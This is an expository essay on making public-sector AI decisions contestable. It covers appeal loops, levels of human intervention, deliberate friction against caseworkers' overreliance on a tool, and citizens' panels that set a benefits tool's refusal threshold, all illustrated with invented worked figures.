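The right to contest a decision is of little use unless the system is built to accommodate it. Alfrink and his co-authors reviewed the research and found 19 papers with practical suggestions, which they used to develop a framework for contestable AI. They define contestable AI systems as those that are open and responsive to human intervention throughout their lifecycle and that establish a procedural relationship between the people subject to decisions and the people in control.

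The framework has five features. A system should have built-in safeguards against harmful behaviour, let people correct or override it, explain its behaviour, accept requests for human review, and give outsiders tools to scrutinise it as a whole. One suggested safeguard is a second automated system, run by someone other than the council, that checks every decision and sends disagreements to a person. This would also produce an independent record that anyone could later search for patterns.

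Six practices accompany the features. Developers should set limits before they build anything, argue with affected people about how the system represents them, test it before release, test it again afterwards, train users in its limits, and allow third parties to oversee it. Arguing with affected people is the most unusual of these practices. For the benefits tool, developers and claimants could have argued about whether flatmates who share bills count as a couple before the tool refused 500 of them on that ground. Alfrink warns that a one-off consultation easily ends up being just for show, and says any settlement should remain provisional.

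Explaining a decision to people may achieve very little if they cannot influence it. In an earlier project, Alfrink studied a screen that told Amsterdam drivers why a public charging point was charging their electric car at a particular speed. Most drivers who disagreed with the automated decision preferred to charge elsewhere rather than try to influence the policy behind it, which they had no clear way to do. Benefits claimants who disagree with a decision cannot go elsewhere, because there is no competing council to take their application.

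### The five loops and the officials who discussed them

In *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) asked what a city would have to do to let people contest its AI systems. They made a film of just under two minutes about an imagined camera car that detects rubbish in the street. In the film, people feel spied on, the system mistakes belongings for rubbish, and its predictions become outdated. Citizens use explanations to understand what happened, contact the city, discuss the problem with an official and agree on what to do. The city then discards personal data, adds a human check and updates the model regularly.

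The researchers showed the film to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI and interviewed each one, usually for 30 to 45 minutes, between May and September 2022. They used the interviews to build a model of how decisions and objections move through a city. In the model, citizens elect politicians, politicians make policy, developers turn the policy into software, and the software and officials make decisions about citizens. The model also includes five loops of contestation, which run in the opposite direction.

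- In loop 1, people contest individual decisions.
- In loop 2, people contest the development of the system.
- In loop 3, people contest the policy that the system carries out.
- Loop 4 carries the lessons of many decisions and appeals back to the developers.
- Loop 5 carries those lessons back to the politicians.

The cleaner's appeal belongs to loop 1. If an official adds up the successful appeals and tells the supplier about the out-of-date wage data, that is loop 4. If the appeals suggest that the income rule itself is unfair, they belong in loop 5, because a supplier should not decide which mismatches justify a refusal. Under the definitions used here, loop 1 alone leaves the system static, so appeals become part of dynamic intervention only through loops 4 and 5.

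Alfrink and colleagues recommend all five loops but found that the city put most effort into the first two. The city's system for reporting software faults accepted reports from officials who checked the outputs, but not directly from citizens. The city also had no process for using citizens' feedback to retrain its machine-learning models. Policy changed when voters elected a new council, but nobody routinely updated the software's business rules to match. When the city bought a service from a company, it often could not impose new requirements until the next tender, typically after three years.

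The parking system nevertheless changed in response to problems. Alfrink recounts that it became clear only after the city had started using the cars that some circumstances, such as unloading, might justify an exemption. The city then added the human check and the website for objections. The matter reached national politics in 2026, when Schilder, a member of parliament, put written questions to ministers on the day DutchNews.nl published its report. In *Vragen van het lid Schilder* (2026), Schilder asked whether roughly half a million wrong fines a year pointed to a structural problem. This is an example of loop 5, although it took a regulator's study to start it, after years of individual objections and local news stories.

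The officials saw many obstacles. Citizens may not know that an algorithm was used in a decision, and they see only how the decision affects them. Even insiders get confused. One official said colleagues had taken a score of 0.8 on a measure of overlap between shapes to mean 80% accuracy. Complaints also get lost between departments. The official who handles a complaint often cannot change the system, and the developers who can are not supposed to answer the public, though some did so anyway. One interviewee said that the city is quick to treat someone who objects as difficult, but that ten similar complaints should make it wonder whether something is wrong.

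These accounts come from a small group of people reacting to a film they had just seen. Over half of them worked in innovation and research, and no citizens took part. The study is good evidence of what officials expect to go wrong, but it cannot show whether five working loops would reduce the number of wrong decisions.

### When should an intervention become a repair?

As successful appeals accumulate, someone has to decide whether to keep correcting individual cases or change the system. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, provides terms for this choice. A system has intervenability if its interface lets people observe it and step in temporarily in all the ways that make sense for the task. An intervention ends after a set time or a single case, and the system then resumes normal operation. Interventions therefore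 differ from an emergency stop, which shuts the system down, and from reconfiguration, which changes it permanently.

Herrmann ranks interventions on six levels by how much planning they require. The left-hand columns of the table follow his version for decisions about individual cases, and the examples about benefits are invented.

| Level | Intervention | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject an output until new information arrives or a deadline passes | Hold the cleaner's refusal until her employer reports |
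| 2 | Reject or modify one decision | Pay the cleaner |
| 3 | Change data, a threshold or a rule for one case | Enter her payslips and run the tool again |
| 4 | Change a setting to explore its effect on the case | Find out which income figure would have led to payment |
| 5 | Change a setting for some types of future case | Ignore mismatches for people with two jobs until March |
| 6 | Intervene in several connected cases and watch for side effects | Hold every refusal that depends on a disputed rule, including linked housing claims |

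A rare problem calls for an intervention, but if similar problems occur frequently, the system should be reconfigured. Herrmann gives the example of a system that wrongly suspects almost everyone with dual citizenship of social fraud. Overruling it each time would be the wrong response. To spot such problems, managers have to check the records for recurring interventions. Herrmann also notes that staff will not dare to reject a system's output unless their organisation backs them.

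He derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan their work but did not test them. Testing is difficult because systematically designed interfaces of this kind do not yet exist. The taxonomy also gives the power to intervene to the people who use the system, so the cleaner can ask for any of the six interventions but cannot carry them out. A caseworker who used level 5 to change how the tool treats thousands of people would be making policy, even if the change were temporary. A public body would need to say who may make such changes and publish each one when it happens.

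### Why democracies need objections as well as agreement

There is a democratic argument for appeals, although they are usually thought of as private remedies. The philosopher Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree when someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that power is used kindly. Elections give citizens some control by letting them choose who governs, but an elected government can still treat a minority arbitrarily. Pettit therefore wants democracy to be contestatory as well as electoral, with citizens editing public decisions as well as indirectly authoring them. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, summarise this as a requirement that people be able to challenge decisions they think do not track the public interest, through institutions such as courts and ombudsmen.

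Cohen and Suzor use this idea to criticise how AI companies consult the public. Votes and surveys identify what most people want, but a threat to an interest everyone shares may affect only a few people. All residents have an interest in not losing money to a clerical error, but the late wage reports mostly hurt people with several employers, and a majority that has never had the problem might not recognise it.

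A different weakness of discussion aimed at consensus is that participants may agree only because some people were absent, kept quiet or could not put awkward questions on the agenda. Companies often consult people about narrow matters and keep the right to decide which proposals are feasible. A forum may then reach a sincere agreement that leaves out the people who would have objected. Cohen and Suzor want contestation alongside such forums, because it gives those people a way to reopen the question and those in charge a reason to respond.

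Cohen and Suzor identify three conditions for this. People must be able to organise, power must be divided so that someone outside the organisation being challenged can judge the challenge, and the challengers need some information from outside it. The benefits tool would fail all three if applicants could not find one another, the council judged every appeal itself, and only the supplier knew the error rate. Cohen and Suzor write mainly about companies and accept that the right degree of contestability depends on the system.

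Challenging a decision can show that it was wrong without showing what should replace it. If claimants succeed in overturning the tool's threshold of 0.8, the council still has to choose between 0.7 and 0.9. Residents need a way to make that choice together, which objections cannot provide.

### Who complains, and at what cost

The officials in Amsterdam worried about whose complaints the city would hear. Affluent neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish than poorer ones and get better service than the city considers fair. The officials called this "reporting inequality". Some therefore resisted tying changes in a system directly to individual complaints. Others replied that a change prompted by one complaint can still be justified if it benefits most people.

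Suppose that half of the 2,400 wrongly refused applicants are comfortable with official letters and half are not. If 15% of the first group and 5% of the second appeal, the council receives 180 appeals from the first and 60 from the second. Errors then seem three times as common among the confident applicants, although both groups experienced the same number. If different faults affect the two groups, the council will probably fix the wrong one first. Loop 4 can therefore spread the benefit of a few appeals to everyone, or make the system serve persistent people even better than before. Checking a random sample of uncontested refusals would correct this distortion, because the sample does not depend on who appeals.

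People can also use challenges strategically. If every objection suspended a parking fine, drivers who knew they had not paid for parking could object just to delay payment. But if objections suspend nothing, a person wrongly fined five times may have to pay all five fines before the city reviews any of them. A city could suspend payment only for first objections, or for people who receive several fines in a short period, and accept some abuse. Similarly, services that file mass objections for free help people who would otherwise have given up, but they may also make it easy to contest a correct fine.

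Reviewing challenges also costs money. If each appeal takes three hours, the 309 appeals in the example above would take about 930 hours, which is a little over half a full-time post, or nearly eight hours for each corrected refusal. That seems affordable for an office that employs a caseworker to review 10,000 proposals. Talking with every applicant who had a question would cost the council much more. Officials in Amsterdam thought that face-to-face dialogue in every case would often be too labour-intensive, and one pointed out that staff were already two years behind on freedom of information requests.

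Collective complaints address several of these objections. One well-prepared case about the income rule could replace hundreds of separate appeals and include people who would never have appealed alone. Alfrink lists several ways to make this easier. An authority could explain decisions to groups as well as individuals, publish the outcomes of appeals so that people can compare their treatment, and help people with the same problem find one another. Cohen and Suzor add that organising lets people share money and technical knowledge. But they also note that activists often lack an official route for collective challenges, and that a system's design can conceal how many people have the same complaint. Collective complaints can be biased too, because a well-funded association of landlords could organise against the benefits tool more easily than claimants could.

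Courts can hear some of these cases but may be poorly equipped for them. Wagner and colleagues introduce Haitsma's analysis of a 2022 EU judgment on algorithmic profiling in border security. Haitsma found that courts struggle to assess the risks of such systems and to prescribe clear safeguards. Another contributor they introduce argues for replacing individual consent to data use with more collective approaches.

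An ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public bodies, can help someone who cannot afford a lawyer. In Amsterdam, people can turn to the ombudsman after complaining to the responsible officials and filing an objection with an internal committee, and before appealing to a judge. The officials noted that the ombudsman and several other outside bodies act only after an incident and cannot investigate systems on their own initiative. If so, these bodies would miss problems that no one complains about.

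The Dutch parking study suggests what an outside body can do without that restriction. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens questioned ten municipalities and spoke to suppliers, ombudsmen and an interest group, without waiting for a motorist to win a case. It found that municipalities had much the same problems but were looking for solutions separately. An individual objector would probably not have discovered that forty cities were making the same mistakes. The authority recommended better information, regular audits and fairer payment deadlines.

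## Slowing the use of AI on purpose

Most people wrongly refused by the benefits office never appeal, so it matters that caseworkers catch wrong refusals before the letters go out. One way to catch more of them is to add friction, a deliberate step that slows people down so that they think before accepting a system's output. For example, the software could hide the tool's proposal until the caseworker has read the file, or ask for a written reason before it sends a refusal.

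### Where the idea comes from

*Design Frictions for Mindful Interactions* (Cox, Gould, Cecchinato and colleagues, 2016) argues that software designers, who usually try to remove obstacles, should add small ones that give people a moment to reflect before they act. It calls these obstacles microboundaries and compares them to keeping a credit card in a block of ice. The owner can still use the card, but has time to reconsider while the ice melts.

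The idea relies on psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slower, deliberate thinking. Cox and colleagues expect a brief obstacle, or microboundary, to prompt people to switch from automatic to deliberate thinking. In one experiment they describe, people copied numbers more accurately when the font was harder to read, without measurably slowing down. Cox and colleagues contrast microboundaries with "dark patterns", designs that keep people thinking automatically and steer them towards choices they may not want.

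Gordon and Walter (2019), in *Meaningful inefficiencies*, apply a similar idea to city government. In games, unnecessary obstacles between players and their goal make the effort meaningful. Gordon and Walter want civic systems to give people similar room to play with the rules, instead of only carrying out the tasks designers had in mind. They worry that governments design for a "good user" who reports a pothole through the proper channel and wants nothing else. An efficient online form might let the cleaner correct her income but give her no way to object to the income rule.

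The legal scholars Niva Elkin-Koren and Maayan Perel applied the idea to the automated moderation of online speech in their chapter *Democratic friction in speech governance by AI* (2023). In *Speech Contestation by Design* (2023), they describe a post by Manny Marotta, who presents events from a century ago as if they were news. Instagram removed his report of Hitler's election as Nazi party leader in 1921 and rejected his appeal. A court would have weighed the post's educational value against the risk of incitement, other courts might have disagreed, and the public could have joined the debate. An automated filter skips these steps. It also learns from its own removals because the content it flags goes back into the model, as their blog post *Beyond Compliance* (2023) explains.

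Elkin-Koren and Perel propose "contesting algorithms" that automatically challenge a platform's decisions, and independent systems that take over part of the platform's enforcement role. They think ordinary legal procedures could not cope with the volume of posts, and they don't want moderators to pause over every one. Dividing power this way creates friction that could work without slowing down any individual user.

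### Whom the friction slows

A step that makes the caseworker think can protect applicants, but adding steps for applicants themselves usually harms them. In the invented appeals figures, only 240 of the 2,400 people wrongly refused appealed, and each additional form would reduce that number. Extra steps help applicants only in a few cases, such as asking them to confirm before they withdraw an appeal.

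A council can also face friction before it starts using a tool. Green's proposal would create it by requiring agencies to justify an algorithm in writing and win democratic approval. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder requirement already in British law, that public authorities consider how their actions affect equality. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2020 that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased, and nobody had to prove that the software was biased. The duty applies when an authority buys a system and for as long as it uses it.

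Slowing the organisation can be much more efficient than slowing its staff. If the council investigates the income rule before it buys the tool, it may prevent 1,000 wrong refusals a year. If it relies on caseworkers to pause instead, they have to catch the problem again in every file.

### Four ways to slow a caseworker

An office can ask staff to record their own decision before they see the AI's recommendation. People who see the recommendation first tend to keep their own judgement close to it, which is called anchoring. A caseworker who has already written down "pay" has a reason to ask why the tool's recommendation is different. But the benefits office sends its caseworkers only proposed refusals, so they would know the tool's recommendation as soon as a file arrived. The office would have to mix in files with proposed payments, which would give staff more to read.

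With **a forced wait**, the software holds back the advice, or the "accept" button, for a set time. The wait is meant to let people form their own view and then check the advice against it. Cox and colleagues warn that people turn to other work if the wait is too long. A wait also adds no information, so the caseworker won't learn that one of two income figures is out of date by looking at them for another thirty seconds.

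**A required written reason.** Sargeant and colleagues recommend that organisations record whether the reviewer agreed with a prediction and why. They think this is probably the strongest safeguard against rubber-stamping, but researchers still need to find out which kinds of record improve decisions. The office would have to ask staff for their reasons when they accept a prediction as well as when they override one. Staff might paste in a stock phrase or have a chatbot write the reason. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an estimate that 33–46% of online crowd-workers used language models for writing tasks.

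**A warning on uncertain cases only.** Sargeant and colleagues call this selective friction. The reviewer always sees the tool's prediction, but a yellow flag appears when the tool is unsure. They measure uncertainty by Shannon entropy. If p is the tool's estimate of the probability that an applicant is ineligible, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when p is 50% and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. It is about 0.88 at 70% and about 0.29 at 95%. An office that flags every estimate with an entropy of 0.8 or higher would flag those between roughly 24% and 76%.

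The flag is useful only if these probabilities are accurate and people know how to respond to it. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending, but required five written warnings with each report. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges more sceptical. Judges have limited ability to evaluate such a tool, and the score still anchors their judgement.

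### What experiments have found

In the best-known experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing", which means making people reason at the moment of decision. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

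The researchers recruited 260 people online and analysed the answers of 199. Most of those they excluded had repeatedly chosen ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each participant answered two blocks of twelve scored questions, with a different design in each block. In some blocks, participants worked without AI. In others, they immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation, and one version also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The remaining designs slowed participants down by making them decide, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the advice.

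| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Got both ingredient and replacement right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

Friction clearly reduced overreliance, but it undid less than half of the harm from wrong AI advice. When the AI was wrong, people who had never seen its advice still did far better than those who saw it with friction. The three kinds of friction did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives a council little basis for choosing among them.

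Friction also did not improve overall accuracy, probably because people rejected more good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. A rough calculation from rounded averages suggests that, when it was right, people found the correct ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with friction. The overall difference in accuracy was not significant. If the pattern held elsewhere, friction would improve overall accuracy only for tools that were wrong more than about one time in five. It might then suit the benefits tool, which is wrong in 30% of its proposed refusals, but not a replacement that is wrong in 5%.

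The notice shown when the AI was unsure, which is close to selective friction, did no better than the plain explanation. Offices that hope to rely on such a notice may therefore find that it is not enough. However, the participants were members of the public answering questions about food, and they had no training in what the notice meant.

Buçinca and colleagues expected people to dislike the designs that made them think hardest, and participants did report trusting the AI more when it gave its advice at once. The added time depends on the design. A 30-second wait on each of the 10,000 benefits files would add about 83 hours a year, much less than requiring a full decision on each file before the reviewer sees the tool's proposal.

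A newer experiment with generative AI had less clear results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks such as analysing a set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify hidden assumptions in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

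People who looked for hidden assumptions relied on bad output least, and the exercise did not increase their mental load. But the difference was statistically significant only against the group that imagined a changed step. Neither exercise differed significantly from having no friction, and the groups did not differ significantly in how often they rejected good output. From these results alone, an employer could not be confident that adding either exercise would help.

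Participants found the changed-step exercise more helpful, although it worked less well. Asking caseworkers which kind of friction they prefer could therefore lead the office to choose the less effective one. Doing both exercises was no better than doing one, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that combining them may even be harmful.

Explanations would be a less annoying alternative, but they may not work. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that explanations alone do not reduce overreliance, and can increase it by making people trust the AI more. Listing sources looks somewhat more promising. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that Kim and colleagues (2025) found less overreliance when a language model's answers listed sources. Yet participants clicked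 on a source only 22–28% of the time, so many were probably reacting to the source's reputation. A caseworker would have to open a link to the cleaner's payslips to benefit from it.

All these remedies address people who trust AI too much, but the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment mostly did not. An office should find out what kind of mistakes its caseworkers make before it decides to slow them down.

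### Three minutes on every file, or only on some

Suppose the benefits office adds a three-minute step to every file, and the caseworker then catches 35% of wrong refusals instead of 20%, without overturning any additional correct ones. The step takes 500 hours a year and helps the caseworker catch 450 more wrong refusals.

The office could instead slow down only for the 2,000 files on which the tool's output is least certain. If these contain 1,500 of the wrong refusals, then with the same improvement the office would spend 100 hours to catch 225 more of them.

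| | No extra step | On all 10,000 files | On 2,000 uncertain files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra staff time | 0 | 500 hours | 100 hours |
| Wrong refusals caught | 600 | 1,050 | 825 |
| Wrong refusals left | 2,400 | 1,950 | 2,175 |
| Time per additional catch | n/a | 67 minutes | 27 minutes |

The selective version is more efficient, but it leaves 225 more people wrongly refused than the full version. Preventing those refusals would take another 400 hours of staff time, or a little under two hours per person. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much importance the council places on avoiding a wrong refusal.

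Selective friction also misses errors when the tool's confidence score is high. The tool could give the cleaner's refusal a 95% confidence score based on the out-of-date tax record, and her file would then not be flagged. In the example, 1,200 of the 2,175 remaining wrong refusals are in the unflagged files.

Caseworkers may come to read a missing flag as a sign that the file is safe. If they then caught only 5% of the wrong refusals in unflagged files instead of 20%, they would miss 225 more of them, which would exactly cancel the gain from the flags.

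In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), participants relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. The researchers estimated the risk that a person would rely on a confident error by multiplying this kind of reliance rate by how often a model was confident but wrong. The estimated risk was nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Newer models have since replaced both, so the figures matter less than the method, which an office could apply to its own tool.

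The example makes generous assumptions about the benefit of friction. One is that 1,500 of the 2,000 uncertain files are wrong refusals, which means the tool is wrong on three-quarters of them. If the tool refused only people who were more likely than not to be ineligible, and its probabilities were accurate, at most half of those refusals could be wrong. The flags would then catch at most 150 more wrong refusals, at 40 minutes each. That is still less time per catch than slowing every file would take, but the advantage is smaller.

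The example also assumes that caseworkers do not overturn more correct refusals. In the signal detection model, if friction only made them more suspicious, raising the catch rate to 35% on all files would mean overturning about 390 correct refusals instead of 140. To reach 35% and keep that number at 140, their sensitivity would have to rise from 1.21 to about 1.67. Caseworkers should therefore spend the three minutes on checks that help them tell right refusals from wrong ones, such as checking the date of the tax record or opening the payslips.

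A council could include this in its test with closed files by randomly assigning the files to three groups. In one group the caseworker works as usual, in another they wait three minutes, and in the third they spend three minutes checking the payslips. If only the payslip check helped, the delay alone would be useless. The test should run for months, because people may learn to click through a step they see forty times a day. Cox and colleagues left open how this habituation affects microboundaries.

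### When a pause lets prejudice in

A reviewer who stops to think might also rely on a stereotype. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about cases in which the tool's prediction favours the applicant but is flagged as uncertain, and the official overrides it to the applicant's disadvantage. The official may have information that the tool lacks, or may distrust people like the applicant.

In the benefits office, this could happen if the flags also appeared on proposed payments. Suppose the tool proposes to pay a recent immigrant but flags the case as uncertain because its data include few similar work histories. The flag is meant to prompt a closer look at the evidence, but a caseworker could take it as a sign that something is wrong with the applicant and refuse the payment. Sargeant and colleagues would not assume that human discretion corrects the tool. They cite research by Angelova and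 colleagues in which most overrides were no better than random or favoured already advantaged groups.

Some groups may also get more flags than others, even though the rule is the same for everyone. This can happen because a tool's predictions tend to be less certain for groups that are rare in its training data, and because its probabilities can be accurate for the whole population but wrong for one group. The extra flags help people in these groups if they lead caseworkers to check the payslips, but harm them if they lead to suspicion or delay.

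Sargeant and colleagues still consider selective friction legally safer in the United Kingdom than selective abstention, in which the tool withholds uncertain predictions and the official decides unaided. Abstention could put some groups through a slower and less consistent process. Friction keeps everyone in the same process, so an organisation could more easily defend it as a proportionate measure under the Equality Act. This legal argument does not show that friction leads to better decisions. Sargeant and colleagues want researchers to test whether flags lead to different override rates for different groups.

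Without waiting for that research, a council can compare override rates for flagged and unflagged files by group and check a sample of the overrides for accuracy. If caseworkers overturn flagged payments to immigrants more often than other flagged payments, and the evidence for doing so is no stronger, the council should remove or redesign the flag.

### Burdens and the power to place them

Friction for officials can become a burden on the people they serve. Administrative burden is the time, effort and distress involved in getting something from the state. A three-minute check hardly adds to it, but if flagged files join a queue for a specialist, the applicant may wait weeks for the rent money. The council could avoid this by making provisional payments during long checks, though it would fail to recover some of the money paid in error.

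Asking applicants to supply the missing evidence is worse. If the office requires new payslips whenever the tool is unsure, people with the most irregular work have to produce the most paperwork. Those who are ill, read poorly or cannot take time off are the most likely to give up their claims. The office might then record fewer wrong refusals only because some people entitled to the money had given up.

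Whoever decides where to add friction can therefore influence the outcome without changing the rule. A benefits director under pressure to save money could require a three-page form for each override and one click for each refusal. The director could describe the form as a safeguard against careless payments, and the tool's threshold would stay where residents had set it.

Organisations can also use friction to satisfy the law. Sargeant and colleagues explain that the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now generally permits fully automated decisions, subject to safeguards such as the right to contest them. Decisions with "meaningful human involvement" fall outside these rules. An organisation might therefore add a warning and a reviewer to avoid the safeguards, even if the reviewer almost always agrees with the tool. The applicant would then have fewer rights without getting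 a better decision.

Friction remains a static intervention unless the public can control it. For that, the council would have to publish where each delay falls, how many files it flags and what happens to those files. Residents would also need a way to move or remove the delays.

### Should public discussion be easier or harder?

In *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier*, Gao (2026) calls friction a pillar of democracy that restrains radical government and makes participants deliberate. In *Inclusivity in AI-Enhanced Democracy*, Edmond, Mariani and colleagues (2026) hope that friction will help bring about democracy-in-the-loop.

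Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) seem to want the opposite. In *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, they argue that AI should reduce the frictions that keep people from deliberating online. By friction they mean barriers in general, including information overload, hostility between political camps, platforms that let a few loud users dominate, and businesses that profit from outrage. Some of these barriers affect people with little time or education more than others.

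Much of the apparent disagreement comes from this broader use of "friction". Enríquez and colleagues want less friction in getting information, but not in understanding other people and reconsidering one's own view. They even call for friction that keeps participants from going straight to AI-written conclusions. Some of the platforms they praise also slow people down by blocking direct replies and limiting how often people can comment. A council could follow their advice by giving residents a plain-language guide to the benefits tool, and still make its caseworkers pause before refusing anyone.

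The two positions do conflict when the effort of getting information is part of the thinking. Suppose 2,000 residents comment on the tool. At 30 seconds per comment, a panel member would need almost 17 hours to read them all, so busy people may be able to take part only if they have an AI summary. But a summary could leave out the few comments about late wage reports, and members who read only the summary would never know. Enríquez and colleagues themselves cite evidence that language models underrepresent minority views in summaries. As a compromise, members could read 100 randomly chosen comments, which would take about 50 minutes, and note what matters to them before they open the summary. A random sample could also miss a rare complaint, but it would give members something to check the summary against.

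They also disagree about the purpose of discussion. Enríquez and colleagues want AI to reveal agreement that people did not realise they shared. Wichers, in *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, objects that democracy was never meant to resolve disagreements. Both can be right about different questions. Software that shows residents an agreement they had overlooked saves time. But on a question that divides them, such as the cost ratio, software that kept looking for a statement everyone could accept would only delay the vote or hide the need for one.

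## Citizens' panels that set and revise the rules

A mini-public pays a few dozen residents to spend a weekend learning how the benefits tool works, so that they can consider the cost ratio on everyone's behalf. A council could instead put the ratio to a vote of all residents, but few of them have any reason to study the tool that closely. If the panel's conclusions change the tool, and a later round reviews the effects, the panel is giving deliberative feedback.

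Ter-Minassian (2025), in *Democratizing AI Governance*, gives the Boule of ancient Athens as an early example of choosing decision-makers by lot. The city drew its 500 members each year, and they consulted experts on technical matters. Grönlund and Setälä, in *Deliberative mini-publics*, cite the modern theorist Robert Dahl, who argued in 1970 that a randomly selected body could help correct the biases that class and education produce in existing democracies. His "mini-populus" would have had about 1,000 members.

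### One full cycle

The council first has to draw the panel's members. Suppose 4% of the city's adults claim the benefit. A simple lot for 50 seats would select two claimants on average and none 13% of the time. Organisers can avoid this by drawing members to fill quotas. The organisers of the 2019 French Citizens' Convention on Climate matched its 150 members to the population on gender, age, socio-economic background, education, type of location and province.

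The council could reserve eight of the 50 seats for people who have claimed the benefit. That is four times their share of the population, which is hard to reconcile with treating residents equally, but with a proportional two seats, claimants can easily go unheard. Quotas also cannot remove every difference between people who accept an invitation and people who ignore it. One such difference is money, which the French organisers addressed by paying members and compensating them for lost earnings.

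The panel then needs evidence, and whoever picks the witnesses has a lot of influence over the panel. Ter-Minassian reports that some members of the French convention felt experts were steering them, particularly when the advice conflicted with what members wanted. The council could let its own finance department, a claimants' group and the software supplier each choose a witness, and let the panel call others.

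Members also need to see the effect of each ratio. Suppose the tool currently recommends refusing anyone who is more likely than not to be ineligible, and its probabilities are accurate. An analyst could show the panel figures like these, which are invented and leave out the caseworker's corrections.

| One wrong refusal is as bad as | Tool refuses above | Proposed refusals | Wrong refusals | Extra wrong payments |
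|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wrong payment | 50% | 10,000 | 3,000 | 0 |
| 2 wrong payments | 67% | 4,400 | 690 | 3,290 |
| 4 wrong payments | 80% | 3,800 | 530 | 3,730 |

Moving from a ratio of 1 to a ratio of 2 spares 2,310 people a wrong refusal and adds about 1.4 wrong payments for each person spared. Moving from 2 to 4 spares another 160 people and adds 2.75 wrong payments for each. A panel member who would accept two wrong payments to spare one person, but not three, should therefore stop at 2. Members can discuss this choice without knowing the formula for the threshold.

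*Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* compares 22 mini-publics and finds that participants reasoned better when organisers combined early group-building with long deliberation and kept voting to a minimum. A panel that has to produce a number can't avoid voting, but it could vote once, at the end, and take the middle value, say 4.

The recommendation has to be precise enough for a programmer to implement and an auditor to check. For example, it could say, "From 1 April, the tool may propose a refusal only if it estimates the probability of ineligibility to be above 80%, and the panel will review this after a year." "The tool should be more careful with people in need" is too vague to implement or check.

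Someone must then act on the panel's recommendation or explain why not. The French president promised to submit the convention's proposals "without a filter" to a referendum or to parliament, or to put them directly into effect. The government's 2021 climate law drew on the convention's 149 proposals but weakened several key ones, and most never took effect in their original form. A promise like this leaves the government free to decide later what it meant. The benefits council could make a narrower commitment, agreeing to adopt the ratio within 60 days or reject it only on grounds listed in advance, such as illegality or a cost above a stated sum. If each wrong payment costs €1,000, a ratio of 4 would cost about €3.7 million a year, and the panel should know that before it votes.

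After a year, the council re-examines a random 400 of the 3,800 proposed refusals. If the tool's probabilities were accurate, about 14% would be wrong. Suppose the check finds that 96 are wrong, or 24%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. At that rate, every 100 refusals include 24 that are wrong and 76 that prevent a wrong payment. The panel counts each wrong refusal as four wrong payments, so the 24 weigh as much as 96 wrong payments, which is more than the 76 prevented. By the panel's standard, the council would have done better to pay the whole group.

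When the panel meets again, it could keep the ratio at 4 and insist that the supplier correct the probabilities. It could also change the ratio in light of what members have learned. If interviews showed that a third of the people wrongly refused had fallen behind with their rent, the panel might raise the ratio to 6, which would move the threshold to about 86%. The new ratio would reflect a change in what residents want, whereas inaccurate probabilities are a fault that the council should repair regardless. Without the check, the panel would know that people were still complaining, but not whether the probabilities were inaccurate or residents wanted a different ratio.

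It is less obvious who should come back. The original members remember why they chose 4 and can judge whether the tool did what they intended, but after two or three rounds they may think more like council staff than like their neighbours. Replacing half of them by lot each time would be a reasonable compromise.

### How much power the panel has

A panel can follow all these steps and still have no power. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale called the Democracy Levels, modelled partly on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. It measures how much authority an organisation has handed to a democratic process on a particular kind of decision. The paper's term for the organisation that would otherwise decide alone is the "unilateral authority". In the benefits example, this is the council. The examples in the table are not from the paper.

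| Level | What the democratic process does | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The council sets the threshold |
| L1 | Informs the decision | The council asks a panel for advice when it likes, words the question and interprets the answer |
| L2 | Specifies the decision | The panel's threshold takes effect unless the council amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
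| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The council cannot veto the threshold if it is lawful, feasible and within the panel's remit |
| L4 | Starts automatically | A binding panel must meet whenever a check finds that over 20% of refusals are wrong |
| L5 | Governs itself | Residents' bodies, with checks on one another, also decide when panels meet and how they work |

An organisation can give a panel different levels of authority over different decisions. A council might agree to be bound by a panel's decision on the cost ratio but only ask for its advice on the choice of supplier.

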